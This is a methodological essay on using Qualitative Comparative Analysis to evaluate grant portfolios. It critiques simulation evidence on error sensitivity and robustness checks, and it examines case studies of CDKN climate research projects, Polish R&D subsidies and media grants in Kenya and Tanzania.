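| Consistency threshold | Cases | Bad observations | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 20 good ones plus the bad | 1 | about 30% |
| 0.75 | 20 good ones plus the bad | 3 | about 60% |
| 0.75 | 50 | 1 | about 20% |
| 1.0 | 300 | 1 | about 38% |
| 1.0 | 300 | 3 | over 70% |

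With a consistency threshold of 1.0, adding more good cases didn't help. A row with 30 successes and one failure has a consistency of 0.97, which is still below the threshold. Irrelevant conditions can then enter the solution, as happened when the result of one of the twelve invented grants changed. Even so, several QCA programs use 1.0 by default.

A row with one failure can meet a threshold of 0.75 only if it has at least four cases. When 20 cases fall at random into 16 equally likely configurations, each row has about a 3% chance of holding that many. A bad case can also land in an otherwise empty row, where it's the only evidence and no threshold can filter it out.

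Arel-Bundock also measured how well each solution predicted the outcomes of the 16 configurations. Unless the sample was very large and diverse, one bad observation raised the average prediction error by at least 50%, and three could triple or quadruple it. More cases did reduce this error, particularly with the lower threshold.

Evaluators therefore face the double bind in his title. A small set of cases leaves too many rows empty for QCA to find the full rule, but a larger set is harder to keep free of mistakes. For example, if an evaluator has a 2% chance of scoring any one grant wrongly, the chance of scoring them all correctly is 67% for 20 grants, 24% for 70 and 0.2% for 300.

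His simulations may understate the problem for large samples, because they included at most three bad observations regardless of sample size. Three errors in 300 cases is an error rate of 1%, which few evaluators could promise. If the error rate stayed constant as the sample grew, a larger sample would help less than it did in his simulations.

A bad observation is any case that breaks the rule, even one that was scored correctly. A well-designed project that failed because its lead researcher fell ill has the same effect on the algorithm as a typing error. If one grant in ten turns out differently than the rule predicts, a set of 20 will contain two such grants on average, even if every score is accurate.

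The figures apply to a search for causes. In 2021, Baumgartner instead simulated a search for combinations that reliably go with success. The unreduced truth-table rows did best, with the conservative solution close behind. The parsimonious solution was better at finding reliable combinations with no unnecessary conditions, though it did so at a modest rate.

### When several solutions fit equally well

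Sometimes the data support more than one solution, which methodologists call model ambiguity. Suppose every grant with a mentor also had an industry partner, and no other grant had either. Then "M" and "P" would have the same consistency and coverage, and an analyst could not choose between them by any calculation.

Ambiguity can arise even when the truth table has no empty rows. Suppose grants succeed if they have one or two of E, M and F, and fail if they have none or all three. This solution fits perfectly:

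- E and not M, or M and not F, or F and not E

So does this one:

- M and not E, or F and not M, or E and not F

They describe exactly the same successes, but they would lead to different stories about why those grants succeeded.

In Arel-Bundock's simulations, QCA returned a single solution 77% of the time, two solutions 13% of the time and three 2% of the time. One data set produced 72 solutions. He scored only the best solution in each group, following Baumgartner and Thiem's principle that a list of alternatives is correct if one of them is. He acknowledged that this is generous. A list of 50 solutions could get perfect scores even if 49 were wildly wrong, and an evaluator with real data cannot know which one is right. False claims could therefore be more common in the solution an evaluator picks than in the ones Arel-Bundock scored.

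Baumgartner and Ambühl (2020), in *Causal Modeling with Multi-Value and Fuzzy-Set Coincidence Analysis*, warned that the default settings of one QCA package too often left out solutions that fit the data. An evaluator should therefore set the software to return every solution and report how many there are. If two solutions would lead to different advice for a funder, someone has to re-examine the grants.

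### Whether simulation is a fair test

Ragin and the social scientist Wendy Olsen rejected the critics' simulations because invented cases have no history to study. In a real QCA study, researchers know their cases, which should stop them from including conditions that don't matter.

Rohlfing replies that if case studies could always identify the irrelevant conditions in advance, the truth-table analysis would be unnecessary. He imagines a study of why political parties change their positions, with three conditions and one case in each of the eight truth-table rows. A researcher compares the cases in pairs and finds that only a shift in the median voter's views matters. QCA makes the same comparisons when it minimizes the truth table.

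He also points out that a researcher who tries several thresholds to see whether the solution changes is already running a simulation. It would be odd to accept this check within a study but reject the same procedure when a methodologist uses it to test QCA.

Rohlfing is right about irrelevant conditions, but his argument has less force against the narrower claim that case knowledge catches mistakes in the data. An evaluator who reads a grant file may discover that software scored as unused has a thousand users under another name. This corrects the score but doesn't show which conditions caused the success, so QCA is still useful for that. Arel-Bundock concludes that his results reinforce the role of qualitative analysis, partly because it can guard against measurement error.

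This only helps if the evaluator checks every case with the same care. Hug describes a study of union membership in which Italy didn't fit the explanation. The researchers suspected measurement error in Italy but didn't consider it for any other country.

Case knowledge is also easiest to get when there are few cases. *Applying and Assessing Large-N QCA* points out that large sets of cases weaken it, but those are the sets that fill the truth table. A funder with 20 grants could realistically read every file and interview every grantee. With 300, it would probably have to rely on database fields and a sample of files.

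### Checking how robust a solution is

One remedy is to vary the analyst's choices and see what survives. Oana and Schneider (2021), in *A Robustness Test Protocol for Applied QCA*, turned this into a set procedure, with software and an example on life expectancy around the world. It has three main parts:

1. The evaluator changes one setting at a time, such as a calibration anchor or the consistency threshold, to find the range over which the solution stays the same.
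2. The evaluator runs several plausible alternative analyses, which may change more than one setting at once. The part of the original solution that survives all of them is its robust core.
3. The evaluator checks how far consistency and coverage change, and which cases are affected. A case is shaky if only the original solution covers it, and possible if only the alternatives do.

Suppose the original solution is "E and M, or M and F", but a stricter threshold leaves only "E and M". The robust core is then "E and M", and the successful grants that had a mentor and long funding but no experienced lead are shaky cases. The funder learns much more from this than from knowing only that the solution changed.

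Software for such checks is still growing. The qcaERT package tests calibration and cut-offs, and can repeat the analysis with one case left out at a time or on random subsamples. R-universe's *Package* (2026) lists user guides for it updated in November 2026.

Leaving out one case at a time is a useful check, but it misses some dangerous errors. When Hug removed each of his 16 countries in turn, the answer changed only for Ireland and Belgium, each the only case supporting one version of a route. Removing Japan or New Zealand made no difference, although a wrong outcome for either would have added a false route. An evaluator with a small set of grants should also reverse each outcome in turn, which takes only one run per grant.

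Neither check can establish that a solution is true. Rohlfing points out that nobody knows the right answer for real data, so a solution may survive every test and still be wrong. For example, a condition that matched the outcome perfectly in 15 grants by chance could easily survive every change of threshold. Some instability is also to be expected. *Applying and Assessing Large-N QCA* argues that QCA is meant to be sensitive to individual cases, so researchers have to judge a change in the solution by what they know about the subject.

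### Building solutions from the bottom up

Another remedy is to change the algorithm. QCA starts with full configurations and removes conditions one at a time. Coincidence analysis, Baumgartner's alternative, works in the opposite direction:

1. It tests each single condition, present or absent, and keeps those that meet the consistency threshold.
2. It tests pairs, then combinations of three and so on, skipping any that contain a combination it has already kept.
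3. It joins the combinations it has kept with "or", trying the shortest lists first, until they meet a threshold for coverage as well.

Baumgartner and Ambühl show why the direction matters with 27 invented cases and a threshold of 0.75:

| Combination | Cases with it | Cases that also have the outcome | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B and C | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| A and B | 11 | 8 | 0.73 |
| A | 20 | 15 | 0.75 |

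QCA keeps C because "A and B and C" passes but "A and B" fails. It doesn't test removing B as well, which would raise the consistency again. Its solution, "A and B and C, or A and not B and not C", covers two-thirds of the cases with the outcome. Coincidence analysis tests A first and stops there, because A passes and covers every case with the outcome.

They then compared the two methods in 48 types of test with known answers. Each type used 30 to 50 random rules with three or four conditions. The data could include an irrelevant condition, lack a relevant one, omit at least half of the possible configurations, or contain enough noise to reduce the true rule's consistency and coverage to 0.8.

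When the data had no noise and no missing cause, QCA and coincidence analysis both gave correct answers every time, even with half or more of the configurations missing. This is good evidence for Baumgartner and Thiem's claim that limited diversity makes parsimonious solutions incomplete rather than false. When the data combined noise with other defects, QCA's accuracy fell steeply in some tests, while coincidence analysis remained reasonably accurate.

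Part of coincidence analysis's advantage came from often returning no solution when the data were poor, which avoided false ones. It also returned several solutions more often than QCA with crisp and fuzzy data, which gave it more chances to include a correct one. But in the worst crisp-set tests, its main advantage was removing irrelevant conditions more reliably. It recovered the complete rule about as often as QCA in most tests and more often in a few.

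The developers of coincidence analysis produced these results, and they gave every configuration roughly the same number of cases. Arel-Bundock had found that QCA needs far more cases when they are spread unevenly across configurations, so these conditions favoured both methods.

Swiatczak and Baumgartner (2024), in *Data Imbalances in Coincidence Analysis*, tested the method on uneven data, using 108,000 fuzzy-set data sets based on 1,000 random rules. They ran it at every threshold from 0.65 to 1.0 in steps of 0.05 and kept the models that scored best for fit and robustness. When about a third of the configurations were missing but the data had no noise, at least 98% of outputs included a correct model. With noise, accuracy fell significantly because the method could no longer reliably exclude false causes. Building models from the bottom up, as coincidence analysis does, therefore reduces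 the damage from bad observations but does not remove it.

Imbalance worsened the results from noisy data, and an imbalanced outcome did more harm than imbalanced conditions. A funder would have an imbalanced outcome if nearly all its grants succeeded or nearly all failed. Imbalanced conditions caused problems even without noise. A cause present in only 10% or 20% of cases tended to drop out of the models, because the other causes covered almost all the successes without it. If a cause was present in 80% or 90% of cases, it covered most of the successes by itself and the other causes dropped out.

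## Twenty climate research projects: a funder's own analysis

A simulation can show whether QCA recovers a known rule, but with real grants someone also has to decide what counts as success. The Climate and Development Knowledge Network (CDKN), which used British and Dutch government money to fund research and advice on climate change for developing countries, had to decide this for its own portfolio. *Shedding light on causal recipes for development research uptake* (Scholz, Kirbyshire and Simister, 2016) analyses 20 CDKN research projects to find out what led people to use their results. It includes the scoring rules and all three solutions, so an outsider can check much of the work by hand.

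The authors all worked for or advised CDKN. Vera Scholz advised it on monitoring and evaluation, Amy Kirbyshire coordinated its research programme, and Nigel Simister had advised on its monitoring since 2010 as an associate of INTRAC, a non-profit that trains and supports civil society organisations. The monitoring team had never used QCA before.

### Twenty projects and thirteen conditions

CDKN had about 50 completed projects, and the team analysed the 20 that had full information on every condition and on the outcome. Outcome information was harder to get because CDKN reviews a project's impact only six months to two years after it ends. Most of the 20 therefore dated from 2010 to 2012, before CDKN changed how it commissioned research. Scholz and colleagues warn that this may have biased the selection.

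The outcome was "research uptake", meaning that officials, funders, international bodies, civil society groups or businesses used the research directly or indirectly within two years. Ten of the twenty projects achieved it.

The team chose 13 conditions based on CDKN's theory of change, its account of how research influences policy. One researcher scored each project on four-point scales, using proposals, progress reports, citation searches, staff knowledge and written answers from grantees. A second researcher, and sometimes a third, checked the scores. The team settled disagreements by discussion, relying partly on what the project manager remembered.

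Scholz and colleagues acknowledge a risk of bias, because some of the people who scored the projects had also helped write the theory. They describe no attempt to hide the outcome from the scorers. The grantees' answers were also evidence for both the conditions and the outcome, so an enthusiastic grantee could have raised both scores.

These are the counts after the team had converted the scores to yes or no:

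| Condition | Projects with uptake (of 10) | Projects without uptake (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Credible, good-quality research | 10 | 7 |
| Strong communication of results | 9 | 3 |
| Demand from policymakers | 8 | 2 |
| Engagement of the intended users | 8 | 2 |
| Policy-relevant knowledge gap | 8 | 5 |
| Influence on debates | 8 | 5 |
| Local or national scale | 6 | 4 |
| Previous relationship with policymakers | 6 | 4 |
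| Fit with CDKN's other work, in design | 5 | 2 |
| Fit with CDKN's other work, in delivery | 5 | 3 |
| Plans for work after the project | 5 | 5 |
| Receptive policy environment | 3 | 6 |
| Stable country | 3 | 7 |

The team dropped the last two conditions before running QCA because they "behaved contrary to logic", which is a questionable reason. The difference for stable countries, three successes against seven failures, is larger than the difference for credibility. It may be due to luck or to a poor measure, since both conditions came from national indices, which are weak evidence about a city government or an international audience. But by keeping the conditions that fit the theory and removing two that didn't, the team made the final result look more favourable to the theory than the full data were.

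### How four levels became two

The team had prepared the scores for a fuzzy-set analysis but ran only a crisp-set one, as a first attempt. For most conditions, they counted a score of 0.66 or 1 as present and a score of 0 or 0.33 as absent.

The threshold for the outcome was lower, and a score of 0.33 was enough. On the scale, this score meant that clear pathways to policy change were still open and someone was doing work informed by the research. A project could therefore count as a success before any policy had changed. In a fuzzy analysis, a project scoring 0.33 would have been more outside the set of successes than inside it.

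Scholz and colleagues explain that two or three years is a short time to see a policy change. That is a reasonable argument for setting a low threshold for success, but doing so changes the question from what gets research into policy to what keeps it under consideration. They don't report how many of the ten successes scored only 0.33, so a reader can't tell whether the findings would hold under a stricter definition.

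After a first look at the results, the team also changed the rule for two conditions, engagement and planning for later work. It decided that the original threshold was too low to be meaningful and counted only a score of 1 as present. This may well have been right, but the study doesn't include the results under the old rule. The change also had a side effect for engagement, described below.

### Three combinations

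The first run used 11 conditions. Eight of them appeared in its intermediate solution, and the team repeated the analysis with those eight to see which it could do without. The final intermediate solution had three combinations:

| Combination | Successes covered |
|---|---|
| Credibility, communication, engagement, demand and influence on debates | 8 |
| Credibility and fit with CDKN's work in delivery, without a policy-relevant knowledge gap | 1 |
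| Credibility, communication and a policy-relevant knowledge gap, without influence on debates | 1 |

Each combination had a consistency of 1.0, and together they covered all ten successes. Every successful project had credibility, so the team added it to each combination afterwards, although it was not one of the eight conditions.

The second and third combinations each describe a single project, and each includes the absence of something that should help. In the published figures, the three failed projects that fitted well with CDKN's work in delivery all addressed a policy-relevant gap. The one success covered by the second combination did not, so the software kept that absence as part of the explanation. Similarly, all three failed projects with strong communication had influenced debates, while the success in the third combination had not.

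The project behind the second combination studied coastal policies in Belize, Ghana, Kenya and Vietnam that could cut emissions, help people adapt and improve livelihoods. Scholz and colleagues write that the project's lack of policy focus may have "played an active part in the uptake it achieved", though they add that this needs more thought. One project can't support that reading. A safer one is that the project succeeded for reasons the conditions don't capture.

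Two of the authors seem to have moved towards that view. INTRAC's *Qualitative Comparative Analysis (QCA)* (2017), a short guide by Simister and Scholz, gives different explanations for the two exceptions. One succeeded because another CDKN team had introduced the research to policymakers in a different part of the world. The other succeeded because its findings were so useful and timely that policymakers used them without having been involved. Neither explanation was a condition in the analysis, and the team found them by going back to the projects.

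### A project with the main combination

In May 2010, temperatures in the Indian city of Ahmedabad reached 46.8°C, and about 1,344 more people died that month than normal. The Natural Resources Defense Council, a US environmental group, and the Indian Institute of Public Health then worked with the city government on a plan for future heat waves. CDKN funded the research, and Scholz and colleagues use the project as their first example of the main combination:

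- **Engagement.** The city government was a partner in the project. It signed a memorandum of understanding and appointed an officer to lead its side of the work.
- **Demand.** City officials had not realised how deadly the heat wave was until the researchers showed them the estimated deaths. After that they wanted a plan.
- **Communication.** The researchers wrote short briefs with recommendations for each vulnerable group. They launched the plan at the start of a hot season, with a media campaign.
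- **Credibility.** Peer-reviewed journals published parts of the research.
- **Influence on debates.** The plan had wide press coverage, and officials from at least four other cities expressed interest in doing something similar.

The city adopted its Heat Action Plan in 2013 and set aside $100,000 for the first phase.

Other accounts of the project complicate the story about demand. According to CDKN's *Addressing heat-related health risks in urban India* (2014), the researchers approached several city and state leaders, and Ahmedabad's government was the most eager to act. The project team's own paper, *Development and Implementation of South Asia's First Heat-Health Action Plan in Ahmedabad* (Knowlton, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2014), says the team chose the city partly because its government had strong interest, significant capacity and experience of disaster planning after a 2001 earthquake.

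So the researchers built some of the demand and found some of it by looking for a willing partner. QCA gives the project the same score either way. If researchers can build demand, a funder could pay them to do so, but if demand mostly reflects which partner they picked, the funder should look for applicants who already have a willing user. The city's capacity, which was not among the conditions, may also have mattered.

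The project also shows how much a yes-or-no outcome can leave out. Hess, LM and colleagues (2018), in *Building Resilience to Climate Change*, estimated that the plan prevented about 1,190 deaths a year in 2014 and 2015, with a 95% confidence interval of 162 to 2,218. This estimate is fragile because several authors worked for the organisations behind the plan, and without the 2010 data none of the differences in death rates was statistically significant. Yet a plan that may have saved hundreds of lives got the same crisp score as the coastal project, whose main policy success was that it reportedly informed two national climate documents. The city still reviews the plan every year, according to The Hindu, although not everything in it gets done.

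### How much could be luck

If 20 cases were equally likely to have any combination of conditions and coin tosses decided their outcomes, the truth table would have no contradictory rows 69% of the time with eight conditions, and about 95% of the time with the eleven in CDKN's first run. The perfect consistency is therefore very weak evidence of a real pattern.

However, the final table was probably smaller. The conservative solution includes only six conditions, even in the two terms that cover a single project. A row that can't merge with another should keep every condition in the table, so the final run apparently had six conditions and 64 rows. In the same solution, the ten successes filled only five rows, with four, three, one, one and one projects, and the ten failures could have filled at most ten more. If coin tosses decided the outcomes of 20 projects in no more than 15 rows, every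 row would be all successes or all failures at most 3% of the time.

That figure isn't reassuring, because the team narrowed the list to six conditions after seeing which ones appeared in the first solution. There are 462 ways to choose six conditions from eleven. If each choice had a 3% chance of giving a clean table from coin tosses, about 14 would do so on average.

The main combination has much stronger support than the other two. All eight projects that had it succeeded. If the ten successes had fallen at random among the 20 projects, the chance of this would be about 1 in 2,800. That figure needs correcting because the team examined many combinations. As a later subsection explains, two of the conditions are enough to identify the same eight projects. Thirteen conditions form 78 pairs, and multiplying the chance by 78 raises it to about 3%. This correction is lenient, because the search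 also covered longer combinations and absent conditions. Still, luck alone is not the most likely explanation for the eight successes. Luck could easily explain the record of the other two combinations, since any single project had an even chance of success.

The evidence that credibility is necessary for success is weak because it depends on three projects that lacked credibility and failed. The other 17 of the 20 projects had credibility, so all ten successes would have had it by chance about 10% of the time.

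Schneider's *Realists and Idealists in QCA* lists three standards that most QCA researchers apply to a necessary condition: it should be consistent, empirically relevant and conceptually meaningful. Credibility is perfectly consistent, and it makes sense that officials prefer research they can trust. But its empirical relevance is low, because nearly every project had it. *The Role of School Health Promotion in Students’ Dietary Intake*, a QCA of Dutch schools by Vonk, van Empelen and colleagues (2024), gives the usual minimums as 0.6 for coverage and 0.5 for a stricter measure called relevance of necessity. Credibility has a coverage of 10/17, or 0.59, and a relevance of necessity of 0.3, which here equals the share of failed projects that lacked credibility.

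The scoring was also generous. A project could count as credible if the researchers had submitted their results to an international journal without much help from CDKN. The coastal project's article was submitted but apparently never published. If the team had required publication, credibility might have been present in only nine of the ten successes, and therefore not necessary for success.

### What one wrong outcome would do

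The eight projects with the main combination fell into three rows, which differed in whether the project fitted with CDKN's work in delivery and whether it addressed a policy-relevant gap. This makes it possible to work out what would have happened if one of the eight had failed, using a consistency threshold of 0.80:

| Row with the changed outcome | New consistency of the row | Effect on the main combination |
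|---|---|---|
| Fit and gap (4 projects) | 0.75 | Now also requires a lack of fit with CDKN's work |
| Gap but no fit (3 projects) | 0.67 | Now also requires either both fit and gap, or neither |
| Neither (1 project) | 0 | Now also requires a policy-relevant gap |

For seven of the eight projects, changing that project's outcome alone would make the absence of a supposedly helpful condition part of a route to success. With a threshold of 0.75, the row of four projects would still pass after one such change, so the number would fall from seven to three.

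This kind of error is quite possible when a project can count as a success before any policy has changed. A funder should therefore pay attention to the conditions the eight projects shared, and be careful with what the solution implies about fit or knowledge gaps.

### Conditions that overlap with success

A more serious problem is that some of the conditions partly measure the outcome. To score 1 for influence on debates, a project needed evidence such as invitations to present the research in important forums, or references to it by influential people. The team also counted research as taken up if people were still actively discussing it in key policy forums, so influence and uptake are likely to go together.

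This is easy to see in the second example of the main combination, a Red Cross/Red Crescent Climate Centre project that designed 25 games to teach decision-makers about climate risk. Scholz and colleagues cite games played at the White House and with the World Bank when they describe the project's uptake, then mention both institutions again as evidence of its influence on debates.

In Ahmedabad, much of the influence came after uptake. The press coverage and the interest from other cities were reactions to a plan the city had already adopted, so they can't have caused the city to adopt it.

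Engagement has a similar problem, which the change of threshold made worse. These were the top two levels of the scale:

| Score | Definition |
|---|---|
| 0.66 | The project consulted or involved policymakers throughout its development and implementation |
| 1 | Outside stakeholders asked for the project's outputs after it ended and took an active part in it, for example as partners |

Most people would call the first of these strong engagement. After the team raised the threshold, only the second counted as present. But people who ask for a project's outputs after it ends are already close to using them. The study still describes the main combination as strong engagement "throughout the research project", which is closer to the first level.

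Demand and engagement also overlap with each other, because a policy body that took an active role in a project counted as evidence for both. In the games project, for example, Scholz and colleagues cite the role of the UN's disaster reduction office, a partner, under both headings. QCA is unlikely to separate the two conditions when they share so much evidence.

A funder could avoid some of this by using only conditions it can score before the outcome is known. The demand shown in a proposal is one such condition, at least in principle. Scholz and colleagues admit that some letters of support mean more than others, although they scored them all the same.

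### What QCA added to a simple table

The parsimonious solution gives two shorter versions of the main combination:

- demand and communication
- demand, engagement and influence on debates

Each covers the same eight projects with perfect consistency, so the data can't show which is right. A funder following the first would look for interested policymakers and pay for good communication, while one following the second would involve policymakers in the research and seek a wider audience. The published combination includes all four conditions, so readers can't see that there is a choice between the two.

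"Demand and communication" is the better candidate because it leaves out the two conditions that overlap most with success. The published tables contain enough information to work out how all 20 projects divide on these two conditions:

| | Uptake | No uptake |
|---|---|---|
| Demand and strong communication | 8 | 0 |
| Demand only | 0 | 2 |
| Strong communication only | 1 | 3 |
| Neither | 1 | 5 |

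The single-condition counts had already shown that demand was present in eight of the ten successes and only two of the ten failures. A rule that predicts success whenever there is demand therefore gets 16 of the 20 projects right. Also requiring good communication raises this to 18, because both failed projects with demand had communicated their results poorly. The other two combinations bring the total to 20, but each describes a single exception.

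QCA's main contribution was therefore to identify two projects in which demand was not enough for success. This finding is useful and fits the idea that conditions work in combination. Among projects with demand, all those with good communication succeeded and all those with poor communication failed, but communication made little difference among projects without demand. Only two projects had demand and poor communication, and if one of them had succeeded, the evidence that demand needs good communication would have been much weaker. A cross-tabulation of the two conditions would also have shown the pattern, although the team would first have had to pick this pair from 78 possible pairs.

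Scholz and colleagues were more interested in the conditions that the solution left out. CDKN had assumed that all the conditions would help, and they were surprised that previous relationships with policymakers, fit with CDKN's strategy and plans for later work played no notable role. Fit with CDKN's work in delivery does appear in the second combination, though only for one project.

The finding about relationships needs more caution. Six of the ten successes had a previous relationship, compared with four of the ten failures, and twenty projects are too few to rule out a sizeable effect. A relationship may also work by creating demand. According to the analysis, this happened in Ahmedabad, where early contact with the researchers led the city to ask for the work. When an analysis includes both an early cause and a later condition it produces, the early cause can drop out of the results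 because the later condition already explains the outcome. A funder that stopped valuing relationships on this evidence might end up with less demand for the research it funds.

The study also reports no separate analysis of the failures, but a rough one is possible from its counts. Eight of the ten projects without demand failed, a consistency of 0.80. This may be as useful as the main combination to a funder choosing between proposals, because the funder has to judge only one condition and can do so before spending any money.

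### What the authors thought of the exercise

Scholz and colleagues considered QCA most valuable for testing the assumptions in a theory of change. They also liked that it made the team look at combinations of factors, since CDKN's earlier reviews had tended to focus on one at a time. The results mostly confirmed what CDKN already believed, with a few surprises, and suggested where to look more closely. INTRAC reported a year later that the findings had led the research team to revise its theory of change and had informed new commissioning, but neither publication shows that later projects did better as a result.

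The costs were higher than the team expected for an internal project, mainly because of the scoring and the software. CDKN already had most of the data, but organising it and scoring it consistently still took a lot of work. The team found little guidance that beginners could follow and eventually hired a consultant for a few days, mostly to help with the software. INTRAC warns that the program doesn't make clear how users should choose between its options, and that different choices can lead to different findings. Scholz and colleagues would recommend QCA as part of regular monitoring only to organisations that already collect this kind of data and have a flexible monitoring system.

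They also describe problems that other research funders would probably share:

- **Timing.** If the evaluator waits for results to appear, the staff who knew the project may have left. If the evaluator starts early, slow successes look like failures.
- **Candour.** Policymakers may not say what changed their minds, and researchers may not reveal how they got a hearing. Any such gap can exclude a project.
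- **Pressure to show success.** Staff often have reasons to write about the successes and leave the failures undocumented.
- **Too few projects.** With only 20, the team couldn't analyse local and global research separately, although the routes to uptake may well differ.

The authors planned to add newer projects, perhaps 15 to 20 a year, and to run a fuzzy-set analysis that would separate changes in policy from weaker kinds of use. The new projects would also provide a fairer test of the main finding, because the team could score demand and communication before it knew the outcome, then check whether projects with both still succeeded more often than the rest.

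## Evaluations of other project portfolios

*The potential of consecutive qualitative comparative analysis as a systematic strategy* (Krupnik, Szczucka and colleagues, 2023) describes two studies of Poland's biggest research and development (R&D) subsidy scheme for companies. The evaluators repeated their analysis, as CDKN's team had hoped to do, and produced three models across the two studies. Their explanation of success changed each time.

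### Three models of Polish R&D subsidies

The scheme pays companies to develop new products and bring them to market. In all three models, the outcome was income from the subsidised research.

| | Model 1 | Model 2a | Model 2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy programme | Smart Growth (2015–2021) | Innovative Economy (2007–2014) | Innovative Economy (2007–2014) |
| Companies | 36 | 82 | 35 |
| Evidence | Agency records | Agency records | Agency records and interviews |
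| Conditions | 5 | 7 | 6, merged from 13 |
| Routes to success | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Consistency | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Coverage | 0.83 | 0.49 | 1 |

The company counts come from the captions of the published models. The text of the article gives 89 companies for Model 2a and 34 for Model 2b, and doesn't explain why these counts differ from the captions.

In Model 1, companies tended to succeed if they were larger than microenterprises (firms with fewer than ten staff) and had already brought new products to market. Social scientists call this a Matthew effect, in which those who start with an advantage gain more. If every score was yes or no, the published consistency and coverage imply that 15 of the 20 companies with both features succeeded, compared with three of the other 16. A gap that large would arise by chance only about once in 1,000 tries, so the pattern is probably real, even allowing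 for some searching among the five conditions. But it doesn't show that the subsidies did more for these companies, because every company in the study received one and established firms might have earned the income anyway.

When the evaluators interviewed companies afterwards, they learned that they had measured income much too early. Model 1 covered companies that had started their projects three years before, and many of them were likely to earn income soon. Some companies counted as failures were therefore just slow to succeed, which could have biased the result in either direction. If the slow companies were mostly large and experienced, later data would raise the model's consistency. If they were mostly small newcomers, later data would lower its coverage, and part of the Matthew effect would only be a difference in how soon companies earned income.

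The interviews also pointed to conditions missing from the agency's records, such as how important the project was to the company's strategy and how well the company knew its market. Model 1 couldn't explain why some inexperienced microenterprises had succeeded.

For the second study, the evaluators reviewed 69 papers on R&D subsidies, then analysed companies from an earlier programme that had finished their projects three years before. Model 2a used seven conditions, including the company's size, age and experience, and whether it used a subcontractor. The sample of 82 companies is well above Marx and Dusa's benchmark of 34 for seven conditions. The evaluators kept only configurations shared by at least two companies, which guards against explanations based on a single company but left about half of the successes unexplained.

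The larger problem was that nobody could explain the seven routes. Subcontractors seemed to matter, but the records didn't show what they had contributed, or whether using one was just a sign of some other condition missing from the model. The evaluators therefore asked every company in Model 2a for an interview, and 34 agreed.

The interviews led the evaluators to replace "subcontractor" with a broader condition, formal cooperation, which also covered help from other companies in selling the product. They also came to see R&D experience as a supporting condition and not a trigger of success. By now they had 13 conditions, which would give 8,192 possible configurations, so they merged them into six:

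- **Inspiring resources:** the company was large or linked to another company, and had cooperated informally with a research unit before the project.
- **Strategic orientation:** both the project and its expected revenue mattered to the company's strategy.
- **Experience:** the company had experience of R&D projects, of selling the results of R&D and of similar projects.
- **Formal cooperation:** the company used a public research unit as a subcontractor, or involved other companies in selling the product.
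- **Existing business:** the new product resembled the company's other products and used the same sales channels.
- **Stable context:** the market did not change radically.

Krupnik and colleagues sorted the seven routes into two groups. "Motivated learners" lacked experience and made up for it through strategic commitment or by cooperating with partners. "Pragmatic entrepreneurs" relied on existing clients and similar products, and usually had R&D experience. This result is more useful to a funder than Model 1 because it suggests that newcomers with good partners are worth backing.

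The perfect coverage of Model 2b is less impressive than it looks. Krupnik and colleagues say that many other models would also have fitted well, and that they chose between them using their knowledge of the companies. With so many models to choose from, a close fit to 35 companies is to be expected. If the scores were all yes or no, the published figures imply that 22 to 27 of the companies succeeded and that one that failed also fitted a route. Each of the seven routes would then account for an average of three or four successes, if no company fitted more than one. The 55 companies that gave no interview may also have been less successful than those that did.

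Merging the conditions may have created part of the finding about newcomers. A company counted as experienced only if it had all three kinds of experience, but it counted as formally cooperating if it had either kind of cooperation. Many companies could therefore be classed as "inexperienced but cooperating", including some with plenty of experience. If most companies in the set succeeded, this combination would look like a route to success whether or not partners make up for inexperience.

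### Statistics and QCA side by side

The Polish evaluators used QCA partly because earlier studies of subsidies had mostly estimated average effects. In *Multiple Pathways to Policy Impact*, Befani (2013) applied both statistical analysis and QCA to 40 cases of "advocacy uptake", in which campaigning groups used research findings to try to influence government policy. This is an earlier step than the one CDKN studied, since a group can use a finding without persuading any official. The statistical analysis added up the influence of separate factors, while QCA found a small number of pathways that combined them. Befani considered 40 cases enough for moderate generalisation.

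*Methodological bricolage, data pattern detection and realist explanation* (2025) shows more clearly how far the two methods can diverge. The article is about IDH Farmfit, a donor-funded programme that advises small and medium-sized African companies that buy crops from small farmers. The evaluation covered 101 of these companies, and the outcome was whether the advice had convinced the company to change how it did business. Thirty-two consultants and staff ranked the companies they had worked with, and the evaluator combined their rankings to divide the companies into a higher and a lower group.

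A logistic regression, which estimates how each condition changes the odds of success while the others stay fixed, found no significant effect from working with a farmers' organisation. In the truth tables, however, companies with small schemes, crops that keep well and no outside supplier of seed and fertiliser mostly ranked high if they had a farmers' organisation or a training organisation. The evaluator's explanation is that farmers who can store a crop are tempted to sell it to someone else, and a local organisation helps to keep them loyal.

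This is a plausible example of a condition that matters only in some circumstances, but the evidence for it is weak. The evaluator tried different sets of four or five conditions, always including farmers' organisations, and found no clear pattern in most of them. Two of the original thirteen conditions had too much missing data to use, and the remaining eleven allow 210 sets of five that include farmers' organisations. The evaluator kept the one pattern that matched earlier professional experience, and acknowledged the risk of confirming established beliefs.

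The programme's staff recognised the pattern, but most didn't want to limit support to companies that were likely to succeed. A later programme did focus on supply chains that included both companies and farmers' organisations. The evaluation was probably one of many factors in that decision.

### Media grants in Kenya and Tanzania

Hivos, a Dutch development organisation, funded journalists in both countries to produce critical reporting. It wanted to know when this reporting got a response from politicians, businesses or other powerful bodies. After one story, a Tanzanian regulator banned a type of milk powder. Pattyn, Molenveld and Befani (2018), in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis as an Evaluation Tool*, describe the evaluation and what they learned from it.

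The cases were articles, broadcasts and documentaries: 43 of the 87 that the fund had supported in Kenya, and 217 of 527 in Tanzania. The evaluators used fuzzy sets and ten conditions, including the journalist's education, the reach of the outlet and how much the story said about wrongdoing. They set a minimum consistency of 0.8 for sufficiency and analysed each country separately, which produced the following numbers of routes:

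| Outcome | Kenya | Tanzania |
|---|---|---|
| Response from powerful people or organisations | 3 | 8 |
| No response from them | 5 | 11 |
| Response from citizens | 5 | 3 |
| No response from citizens | 6 | 2 |

Forty-three routes are a lot for a commissioner to absorb. The article doesn't give the consistency or coverage of each solution, although it says that coverage was very low for the response from citizens. The evaluators had added that outcome late and reused the conditions they had chosen for the response from powerful people, so the low coverage is not surprising. A funder interested in two kinds of success will probably need separate conditions for each.

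One Kenyan route combined a highly educated journalist, a national outlet, strong coverage of wrongdoing and strong coverage of the background. To understand it, the evaluators interviewed a journalist whose documentary on an audit of elections had led to a press conference and a national debate. Describing one project for each route helps readers understand the formulas, but it can also make a weak route sound convincing.

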